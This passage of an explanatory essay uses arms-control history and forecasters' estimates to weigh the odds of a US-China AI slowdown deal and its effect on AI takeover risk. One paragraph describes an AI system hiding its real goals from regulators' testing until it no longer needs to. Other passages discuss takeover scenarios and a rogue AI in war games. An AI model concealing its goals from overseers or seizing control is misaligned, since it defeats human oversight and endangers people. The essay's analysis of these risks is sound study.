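The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, which reports that an American attempt to bring China into nuclear talks failed in 2020 and that talks in 2023 did not continue. Two cases are too few for a useful estimate, and the 25 percent mostly reflects the formula, which gives 50 percent when there are no cases.

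In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the long-run effects of superhuman AI with a weighted geometric mean of rates from several reference classes, giving less weight to classes he finds less informative. He replaces rates of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, since a single zero would make the mean zero. With this method, the first two rows give 29 percent if weighted equally, and 20 percent if the rivals' treaties get three times the weight of the full list.

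An agreed slowdown has to last for years rather than forever, so the 86 percent is the better guide to whether it would hold. Compared with that figure, *AI 2040*'s estimate of a 48 percent risk of collapse or serious damage within a decade looks pessimistic. But a limit on AI could be more fragile than a limit on battleships, because a country could restart idle chips much faster than it could build a fleet.

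The 86 percent can't be used to estimate the chance of reaching a deal, because all five cases are deals that governments reached. That estimate requires a list that includes failed proposals. Kreps compiled one in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers agreements proposed since 1945 and the dates, if any, when they were signed and took effect. Anyone using it still has to decide whether a proposal made for propaganda counts as an attempt.

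Most counts of arms control agreements include only those that were concluded. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. If such agreements occurred at random at the average rate for all three decades, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 96 percent. At the average rate for the 2000s and 2010s, it would be 39 percent. Both figures cover any verified agreement between any countries, so the chance of one between the United States and China on AI must be much lower.

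The number of precedents also depends on what qualifies as a verified agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War.

### The main cases

The starting points in this table are debatable. For SALT, the starting point is the first Soviet bomb test, and for the Montreal Protocol it is the first scientific warning about the ozone layer.

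| Case | From recognised danger to limits | Did rivals give up something they thought decisive? | Could others check compliance? | How long the limits lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1945; never adopted | The plan required it | Yes, under the plan | Never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 to 1970 | No, the nuclear powers kept their bombs | Largely, through inspections | Since 1970 |
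| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 to 1975 | No | No | Since 1975, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
| SALT to New START | 1949 to 1972 | No, both kept large arsenals | Yes, by satellite and later inspections | 1972 to 2026, with gaps |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2002 to 2016 | Iran restricted its route to a bomb; the United States gave up no weapons | Yes, at civilian sites | About two years before the US withdrew |
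| Montreal Protocol | 1974 to 1989 | No | Largely, through reports and air samples | Since 1989 |
| Asilomar pause | 1973 to 1974 (voluntary) | No | Only informally | About seven months |
| Human cloning | 1997 to national bans; no worldwide treaty | No | Barely | Continuing |
| Germline editing | 2015 to national rules; no worldwide treaty | No | Barely | Continuing, with a breach in 2018 |

No two rivals in these cases both gave up something they considered decisive, and the only plan that required them to do so failed.

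### Limits on rivals' main forces

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 is the closest precedent for trying to stop an arms race early. The United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country could veto the punishment of violators. It offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

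BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis can turn radical proposals into official policy. Both were present in the 1940s, and the world had also seen atomic bombs destroy two cities. AI may cause no comparable visible harm before governments have to decide whether to restrain it. That makes the failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 more discouraging, although the United States and the Soviet Union might have resolved their dispute over who should disarm first if they had trusted each other more.

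Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo prefers to compare an AI deal with the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials of the two hostile countries were in constant contact about supplies and strategy, even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together this way. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government needed persuading that the threat was real. Their cooperation was also breaking down by the time of the Baruch Plan.

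Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for such failures. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so thorough that it exposes weaknesses the other side could exploit. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, a deal needs a level that satisfies

minimum needed to deter cheating ≤ τ ≤ maximum that is safe to allow.

If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even if both sides would be better off without the race. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong argument for better verification technology, though it assumes that monitoring can be nearly perfect and that governments bargain rationally.

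Interwar navies illustrate the theory. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies and newspapers to count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. The superpowers likewise failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but concluded SALT I in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

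The INF Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own country couldn't accept them. The solution included a sensor outside a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. AI data centres are as easy to spot as battleships, but they serve both civilian and military users, as aircraft factories did, and inspectors might learn how a rival's best models work.

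By a rough count, three of these seven attempts at arms control succeeded (43 percent): the naval treaties, SALT I and the second round of INF talks. The Baruch Plan, the interwar talks on armies and aircraft, the 1964 freeze and the first round of INF talks failed. The sample isn't random, since Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to test a theory, and counting the INF talks as one attempt would raise the rate to half.

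Even the successful nuclear treaties left both sides heavily armed. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, according to the Kyiv Independent. Such treaties also did not depend on goodwill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments negotiate partly to gain an advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued this aim alongside disarmament and stability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A Chinese or American official could therefore support an AI deal for selfish reasons.

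Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no negotiations on new limits under way (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026)). The United States and Russia had half a century of practice at such treaties, while the United States and China have almost none. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 agreements, found that limits on national forces were more likely to fail between great-power rivals.

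### Agreements that cost the rivals less

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted because it required little of the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Many people in the 1960s expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but there are only nine today. Scharre and Lamberth call this a tremendous success, though there might have been fewer than predicted even without the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else, but such an agreement wouldn't slow either of them down.

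The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. Richard Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because the country could rely on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its own programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

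Scharre and Lamberth still classify the convention as generally successful because most countries have complied. But a deal that depends on two rivals would fail if one of them cheated on a massive scale. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) sees a close parallel between the convention's verification problems and those of AI. The parallel is weaker for the largest AI systems, because they need huge data centres, while a germ weapon needs only a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten warns that this difference will fade as better chips and algorithms let smaller computers train dangerous AI.

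The Iran nuclear deal failed even though verification worked. It gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman note, none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect, because a new president opposed it.

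The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and every country eventually joined. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and by 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, supported international limits. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

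A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* uses the protocol to show that governments have done similar things before, but cautions that a superintelligence treaty would still be far from normal. That seems a fair use of the protocol. No substitute offers the military and economic power that governments expect from superintelligence.

### Research that scientists held back

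Scientists can act faster than governments when they need only each other's agreement. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety precautions. The pause delayed their work by only a few months, and nobody expected that delay to decide a contest between great powers.

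Human cloning became a practical concern in 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Many countries banned cloning babies, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. An attempt at a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration. Nearly universal opposition to cloning babies was not enough to produce a treaty, but countries showed restraint without one.

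The restraint on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, has had at least one serious breach. The organisers of an international summit said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed before resolving questions of safety and public consent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His breach did not start a race, partly because edited babies offer a government no quick advantage.

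AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harm that would fall on others. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases it has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. It also names 11 plausible but uninvestigated cases, including CFCs and human genetic engineering.

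AI Impacts puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If that is roughly right, people sometimes hold back from very valuable technologies. But much of the benefit would go to the whole world, so a country that holds back doesn't give a rival a decisive lead. The list also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts did not count the technologies that people pursued despite similar concerns.

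### Adjusting for what is different

Historical success rates are probably too high because failed proposals leave fewer records. Scharre and Lamberth's list omits the Baruch Plan, although the plan was official American policy. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, studied ten treaties chosen partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so the study helps explain how treaties succeed but not how often. If the count of three successes in seven attempts misses ten failures, the success rate falls from 43 percent to 18 percent (3 in 17). Some successes also go unrecorded. The superpowers had no formal agreement against deploying neutron bombs but still held back, and similar cases may have escaped notice.

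Kokotajlo argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours agreement. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator, while he thinks advanced AI could do either. If leaders believed this, each country would have a reason to slow down regardless of what the other did. History gives this argument some support. CFCs and fallout from nuclear tests harmed the countries responsible as well as everyone else, and governments restricted both. But these restrictions also required little sacrifice, since industry could replace CFCs and the 1963 test ban still allowed underground explosions.

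The time it takes to negotiate treaties is a reason to lower the estimated odds of a cooperative slowdown. Bennett, who interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, found that most arms control treaties took decades. The Montreal Protocol took 15 years from recognition of the danger, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25. If the danger from AI was recognised in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives publicly warned of extinction, the same intervals would put an AI agreement in 2038 or 2048. Kokotajlo gives an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

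Governments can move much faster when the preparation is already done. The 1963 test ban took effect a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators had been discussing one since 1958. New START entered into force less than two years after talks opened, and its negotiators could build on earlier treaties. Campaigners and sympathetic governments produced the landmine ban in 1997, a little over a year after the conference that launched the negotiations, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. Technical work on verifying an AI deal could therefore make a deal more likely, even while neither government wants one.

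The historical rates can replace some of the invented figures in the earlier five-step example. There, the chance that leaders accept the danger in time and the United States proposes a deal was 20 percent. Three of seven attempts between great powers produced a deal, and five of six deals lasted ten years if the Iran deal joins the five rival treaties. Multiplying these gives

0.20 × 0.43 × 0.83 = 0.07, or 7 percent.

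Including the ten missing failures lowers the result to 3 percent. If leaders came to see AI as a danger to their own countries and the 20 percent used in the calculation doubled, the original 7 percent would become 14. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040* gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, so 3 percent falls below that range, while 7 and 14 percent fall inside it. Much of the spread comes from the 20 percent used in the calculation, for which there is no historical count.

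## Combining branches and forecasters into one risk figure

The odds of a deal affect the overall danger only to the extent that a deal would make AI safer. A forecaster who has odds for every branch and a risk for each can combine them with the law of total probability. If the branches B₁, B₂ and so on are exclusive and exhaustive,

P(catastrophe) = P(B₁) × P(catastrophe|B₁) + P(B₂) × P(catastrophe|B₂) + …

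The combined risk figure is an average of the branch risks, weighted by how likely each branch is, so it always lies between the lowest and highest branch risks.

### The risk within each branch

Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under each *AI 2040* plan, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's medians, and subtracting each from 100 gives the takeover risk.

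| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 72% | 28% | 42% |
| B, sabotage | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 45% | 55% | 25% |
| C, spending the lead | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| D, race | 25% | 75% | 10% |

Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D, even if the exact figures are wrong. Much of the difference comes from the amount of safety research he expects. He estimates that a verified slowdown would allow a million researcher-years of safety work before AI could take over, compared with 200 in a race.

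Even so, more than a quarter of attempts at the recommended plan would end in a takeover. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe, probably early on, while the regulators are still inexperienced. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because a system clever enough to understand its situation might hide its real goals until it no longer needed to.

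The last column is lower because humans can keep control of AI and still end up badly off. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) quotes a warning that if alignment succeeds, a handful of people or even one person could control the world's only army of superintelligent AIs.

The other authors' estimates of takeover risk vary less under the slowdown (Plan A), where they run from 19 to 30 percent, than under the race (Plan D), where they run from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is near the bottom of the Plan D range. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could.

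Some critics are more worried about the slowdown itself. Nate Soares, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people using AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's main hope is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown. Greenblatt put the takeover risk at only 7 percent under Plan A in his earlier scheme. That is well below the *AI 2040* range's low end of 19 percent, but the two plans differ, and Lifland's estimates cover poor implementations as well as good ones.

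Takeover is also a different event from extinction. Qubit reports that members of the team see a 10 to 30 percent chance that misaligned AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15 percent chance of "total catastrophe" under the slowdown. That is lower than any author's estimate of takeover risk for that plan, so he probably meant something narrower than a takeover. Replacing Lifland's 28 percent in the table with Kokotajlo's 15 percent would mix estimates of two different events.

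### A worked total

Suppose a forecaster accepts Lifland's risk estimates and gives the branches the odds below. These odds are invented, but those for the five plans lie within the published ranges. Lifland's comparison has no risk estimate for the "other" branch, which includes a shutdown, so the 50 percent risk used for it is a placeholder.

| Branch | Odds | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
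| A, verified slowdown | 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| B, sabotage | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| C+, domestic regulation | 15% | 55% | 8.3 points |
| C, spending the lead | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| D, race | 40% | 75% | 30.0 points |
| Other | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 60% |

The total would be 55 percent if the placeholder were 0 percent, and 65 percent if it were 100 percent. Half of the risk comes from the race.

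Now suppose the forecaster moves ten percentage points from the race to the verified slowdown. The total falls by

0.10 × (0.75 − 0.28) = 0.047, or 4.7 points,

to about 55 percent. Taking the ten points from domestic regulation instead would lower it by only 2.7, because that branch is already safer than the race.

The forecasters' disagreement about how dangerous a race would be affects the total risk more than their disagreement about the odds of a deal. Raising the odds of a deal from 3 to 15 percent at the expense of the race lowers the total by 5.6 points. Raising the takeover risk in a race from Greenblatt's 45 percent to Kokotajlo's 90 adds 18 points. Greenblatt originally put the odds of a race at 28 percent and Kokotajlo at 30, yet the race contributes about 13 points to Greenblatt's overall risk and 27 to Kokotajlo's. Moving ten points from the race to the slowdown would lower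 Kokotajlo's total by 6 to 7 points and Greenblatt's by 1.5 to 2.6, depending on where each man's estimate of takeover risk under Plan A falls between 19 and 30 percent.

The odds are for a plan actually happening, while the risks assume only that someone attempts it. Lifland's 28 percent already includes the danger that an attempted deal collapses and a race follows, so a forecaster who also counts that future as a race will count it twice. The risks also assume a start in early 2029, so the total is of little use for futures in which AI research becomes fully automated before then.

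### Why the difference may not be the effect of a deal

A campaign that made a deal ten percentage points more likely would lower the risk of takeover by 4.7 points only if the deal itself causes the whole difference between 75 and 28 percent. Statisticians distinguish P(takeover | deal), the risk in futures where a deal happens, from P(takeover | do(deal)), the risk if someone brought about a deal in an otherwise unchanged world. The two can differ because the futures that produce deals may be unusual in other ways.

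Worlds that reach a deal may have more careful governments, for example, which would reduce the risk even without a deal. Or a deal may come only after a frightening incident, when the world is already in trouble. The table gives an invented example of each. In every row, a deal lowers the takeover risk by exactly 30 points.

| Kind of future | Share of futures | Chance of a deal | Risk with a deal | Risk without |
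|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1** | | | | |
| Careful governments | 30% | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Careless governments | 70% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| **Example 2** | | | | |
| After a frightening incident | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| No such incident | 80% | 2.5% | 20% | 50% |

In the first example, careful governments make most of the deals. The average risk is 28 percent in futures with a deal and 69 percent in those without, so a deal appears to lower the risk by 41 points instead of 30. In the second, most deals follow an incident. The average risk is 44 percent with a deal and 54 percent without, so a deal appears to lower the risk by only 10 points.

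The AI Futures Project's war games contain some evidence for the second pattern. Three or four games ended with an international shutdown and a rogue AI at large, and Kokotajlo says the rogue AI was the reason for the shutdown. Comparing those games with the rest would therefore make agreements look dangerous. About ten games began with an informal agreement, and these went better on average. They are a more useful guide to the agreement's effect because the organisers imposed it instead of waiting for players to reach one, though players still chose how to carry it out.

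Like the organisers, Lifland supposes that someone attempts each plan from the same date, so his figures may be closer to causal estimates than a simple comparison of futures would be. But anyone imagining a president who attempts Plan A will probably also imagine one who takes AI risk seriously, and it is hard to keep that assumption from affecting the estimate.

Efforts to bring about a deal can also change the risk in the other branches. Scott Alexander argues this against SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), his name for the strategy of urging companies to stop building superintelligence and their employees to quit even if competitors carry on. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks many actions that make a global pause more likely would hurt humanity's chances if the pause never came. For instance,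 if the employees most concerned about safety resign, they can't make the race any safer. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the argument and thinks a company building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

In the worked total, the branches other than the verified slowdown still have 80 percent of the probability after the ten-point move. If the campaign raised the takeover risk in all of them by about six points as a side effect, it would cancel the 4.7-point gain.

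News can likewise change the odds and the risks together. After the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo moved ten percentage points of probability away from the race, three of them to a verified slowdown. Using Lifland's risk estimates, and 55 percent for everything else, that shift would lower the overall risk by 2.8 points. But the incident was also evidence that AI systems are hard to control. If it raised the estimated risk in every branch by three points, the overall risk would rise slightly despite the lower odds of a race.

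The same caution applies to the gap between LEAP's forecasts of 2 percent by 2100 with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. A war over Taiwan that destroyed chip factories would also slow progress, so the benefit of a treaty could be larger or smaller than eight percentage points.

### Averaging several people's estimates

A panel also has to turn many answers into one. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of the same catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. Their mean is 17.6 percent and their median is 5. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together:

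(0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.0835.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0835/1.0835, or 7.7 percent. All three figures are reasonable summaries of the same five opinions, and the highest is more than three times the lowest.

Taking the mean treats the forecasters like branches, which is right for someone who believes that one of the five is correct but has no idea which. Using the median assumes that a very high or low answer is more likely to be a mistake than an insight, so how extreme the answer is doesn't affect the result. Using the geometric mean of odds assumes that the forecasters' readings of the evidence are equally useful, and averages how strongly they think the evidence points one way or the other.

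| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 60% becomes 95% | 24.6% | 5% | 12.2% |
| 1% becomes 0.0001% | 17.4% | 5% | 1.3% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while the geometric mean can depend heavily on a very low one. This matters for AI risk because some people give tiny probabilities, such as the 0.00002 percent that one of Carlsmith's reviewers reached by multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

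When the estimates are closer to the middle of the scale, the choice of averaging method hardly matters. *AI 2040* reports its six authors' estimates of the risk of takeover under Plan C as roughly 70, 70, 50, 50, 33 and 20 percent. The mean is 49 percent, the median is 50 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 48 percent.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose all five forecasters see an incident that triples their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean is then 20 percent in either order, while the arithmetic mean is 29 percent if they update first and 39 percent if their answers are combined first.

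A forecaster should still use the arithmetic mean of probabilities for her own uncertainty. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, she should say 25.5 percent, by the law of total probability. The geometric mean of odds would give 9 percent, but if she faced a hundred separate cases like this and was right about the even chances, she should expect about 25 catastrophes.

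### When to push the answer further

An average can be too cautious when forecasters have different information. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80 percent. Organisers can correct for this by extremising, which means pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent, for example by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

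*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremised geometric mean of odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. This formula was more accurate than several widely used alternatives, which is good evidence for using it on similar questions, where a large crowd may have many separate pieces of information.

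How to combine forecasts of a rare catastrophe is less clear. Suppose two forecasters both say 5 percent. If both began at 50 percent and found independent reasons for doubt, the combined figure should be about 0.3 percent. But if both began with a base rate of 1 percent and found independent reasons for worry, it should be about 21 percent. Raising the odds to a power assumes the first case and would push the forecast in the wrong direction in the second.

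Extremising is also harder to justify when forecasters have read the same papers and discussed them. The *AI 2040* forecasters share most of their evidence, so if all of them gave a takeover 80 percent, the right combined estimate might be only slightly above 80 percent.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Averages usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test covers quantities from the experts' own field that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively.

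If she is well calibrated, then over 20 questions the truth should fall below her low value about once, between her low and middle values nine times, between her middle and high values nine times, and above her high value once. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as she did. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, giving counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, scores about 0.000001.

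A second score rewards informative answers, since anyone can be safe by giving enormous ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

and falls to zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The organisers then take a weighted mean of the experts' answers to the questions they really care about. In the example of five forecasters, suppose the two who said 1 and 60 percent fail the test, and the others earn weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The combined risk is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.1 percent.

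*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared this method with equal weights in 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, but calibration on the unseen questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. The test was demanding, although Cooke was judging his own method.

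These results don't show whether Cooke's weights would beat the extremised geometric mean on AI questions, because the two studies used different kinds of forecasts and different measures. An AI panel could set the weights using test questions about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales. But an expert who answers those well may still be poor at judging whether a superintelligent system would try to take over, so the weights could favour the wrong people.

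### Medians that do not add up

A further problem arises when organisers combine forecasts of several branches. Suppose three people give the following odds:

| Forecaster | Agreed slowdown | Unilateral slowdown | Race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Mean | 15% | 35% | 50% | 100% |

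Each forecaster's probabilities for the three branches add up to 100 percent, but the medians add up to only 85 percent because they come from different forecasters. Weighting the branches' takeover risks of 28, 55 and 75 percent by these medians gives a total risk of 54 percent. This figure is too low because it treats the missing 15 percent of futures as having no takeover risk.

The simplest way to make the medians add up to 100 percent is to divide each by 0.85. The branch probabilities become 11.8, 29.4 and 58.8 percent, and the total risk rises to 64 percent. This assumes that the missing 15 percent should be split among the branches in proportion to their medians, which no one on the panel said. The means don't need rescaling, because each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100 percent, so their averages do too. Using the means gives a total risk of 61 percent.

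To get a single risk figure, it is better to calculate each forecaster's total first and then combine the totals. That way, each forecaster's probability for a branch is multiplied by their own estimate of the risk in that branch. Kokotajlo's 30 percent chance of a race is paired with his 90 percent risk of takeover in a race, and Greenblatt's 28 percent chance with his 45 percent risk. The three forecasters' totals are 68, 58 and 57 percent, with a median of 58.

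## Can such estimates be calibrated?

Averaging the estimates can't show which forecaster was right. A weather forecaster can check a new result every day, but an agreed slowdown will happen once or not at all. Anyone judging odds of 5 to 20 percent therefore has to look at how the same people, or people like them, have done on other questions.

### What a single outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a slowdown a 15 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 3 to 1, because she gave it three times the probability. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 1.12 to 1, because the second gave that outcome 95 percent and the first gave it 85. An observer who trusted them equally at the start should then be about 53 percent confident in the second. Both forecasters expect no slowdown, so the observer will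 probably learn almost nothing about which of them to trust.

More cases would help distinguish a 5 percent rate of agreement from a 15 percent rate. In 40 comparable, independent cases, the lower rate produces two agreements on average and the higher rate produces six. A judge who decides for the higher rate whenever she counts five or more agreements will be wrong about 5 percent of the time if the true rate is 5 percent, and right about 74 percent of the time if it is 15 percent. Statisticians usually aim to recognise the higher rate 80 percent of the time, which takes 43 cases by the standard approximation and 52 by exact calculation.

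History offers too few comparable cases to calibrate these estimates. Scharre and Lamberth had to go back to ancient India to find 44 attempts at arms control, and a law against poisoned arrows is hardly comparable to a cap on computing power. Asking about a US–China deal separately for each year would produce more forecasts but not more independent cases, because one election or accident could change the answer for many years at once.

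Extinction forecasts are even harder to calibrate. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.0001 percent chance of causing extinction by 2030, or one in a million. To be 95 percent confident that a rate is no higher than that, an observer would need about three million cases in which nothing happened. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, so whenever someone can score them, a forecast of 0.38 percent will look slightly better than one of 3 percent.

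Even ordinary long-range forecasts can become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that many old ones were too imprecise to score, and that others depend on information that is secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected. A forecast of a verified slowdown by 2040 has both problems, because whoever scores it would have to know exactly what "verified" meant in 2026, and the inspectors' reports might be classified.

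### The tournament's near-term questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best test so far of the people who forecast AI catastrophe. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green technology and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

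| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but only if the results were independent. All four happened because AI improved faster than most people expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

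The experts' advantage disappeared when the Institute included all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were then only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters had both been too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields but were more accurate in only one.

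Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. Forecasts of a slowdown would have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives ten independent diplomatic breakthroughs a 5 percent chance each. There is a 60 percent chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said zero every time would get a perfect score and beat the correct forecaster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend formula.

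The Institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run, but so far the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk have all been close to zero. A reader therefore can't use the tournament to choose between the superforecasters' low risk figures and the experts' high ones.

The results justify a fairly narrow adjustment to how much we trust the odds given to a slowdown. If a superforecaster's odds rest on the belief that AI will develop slowly and leave decades for negotiation, they deserve less trust than they did in 2022. The same forecaster's judgement of how Washington and Beijing bargain may still be excellent, since the AI results didn't test it. It is also unclear which way faster progress should move the odds, because it leaves less time for a treaty but gives governments more reason to want one.

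More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

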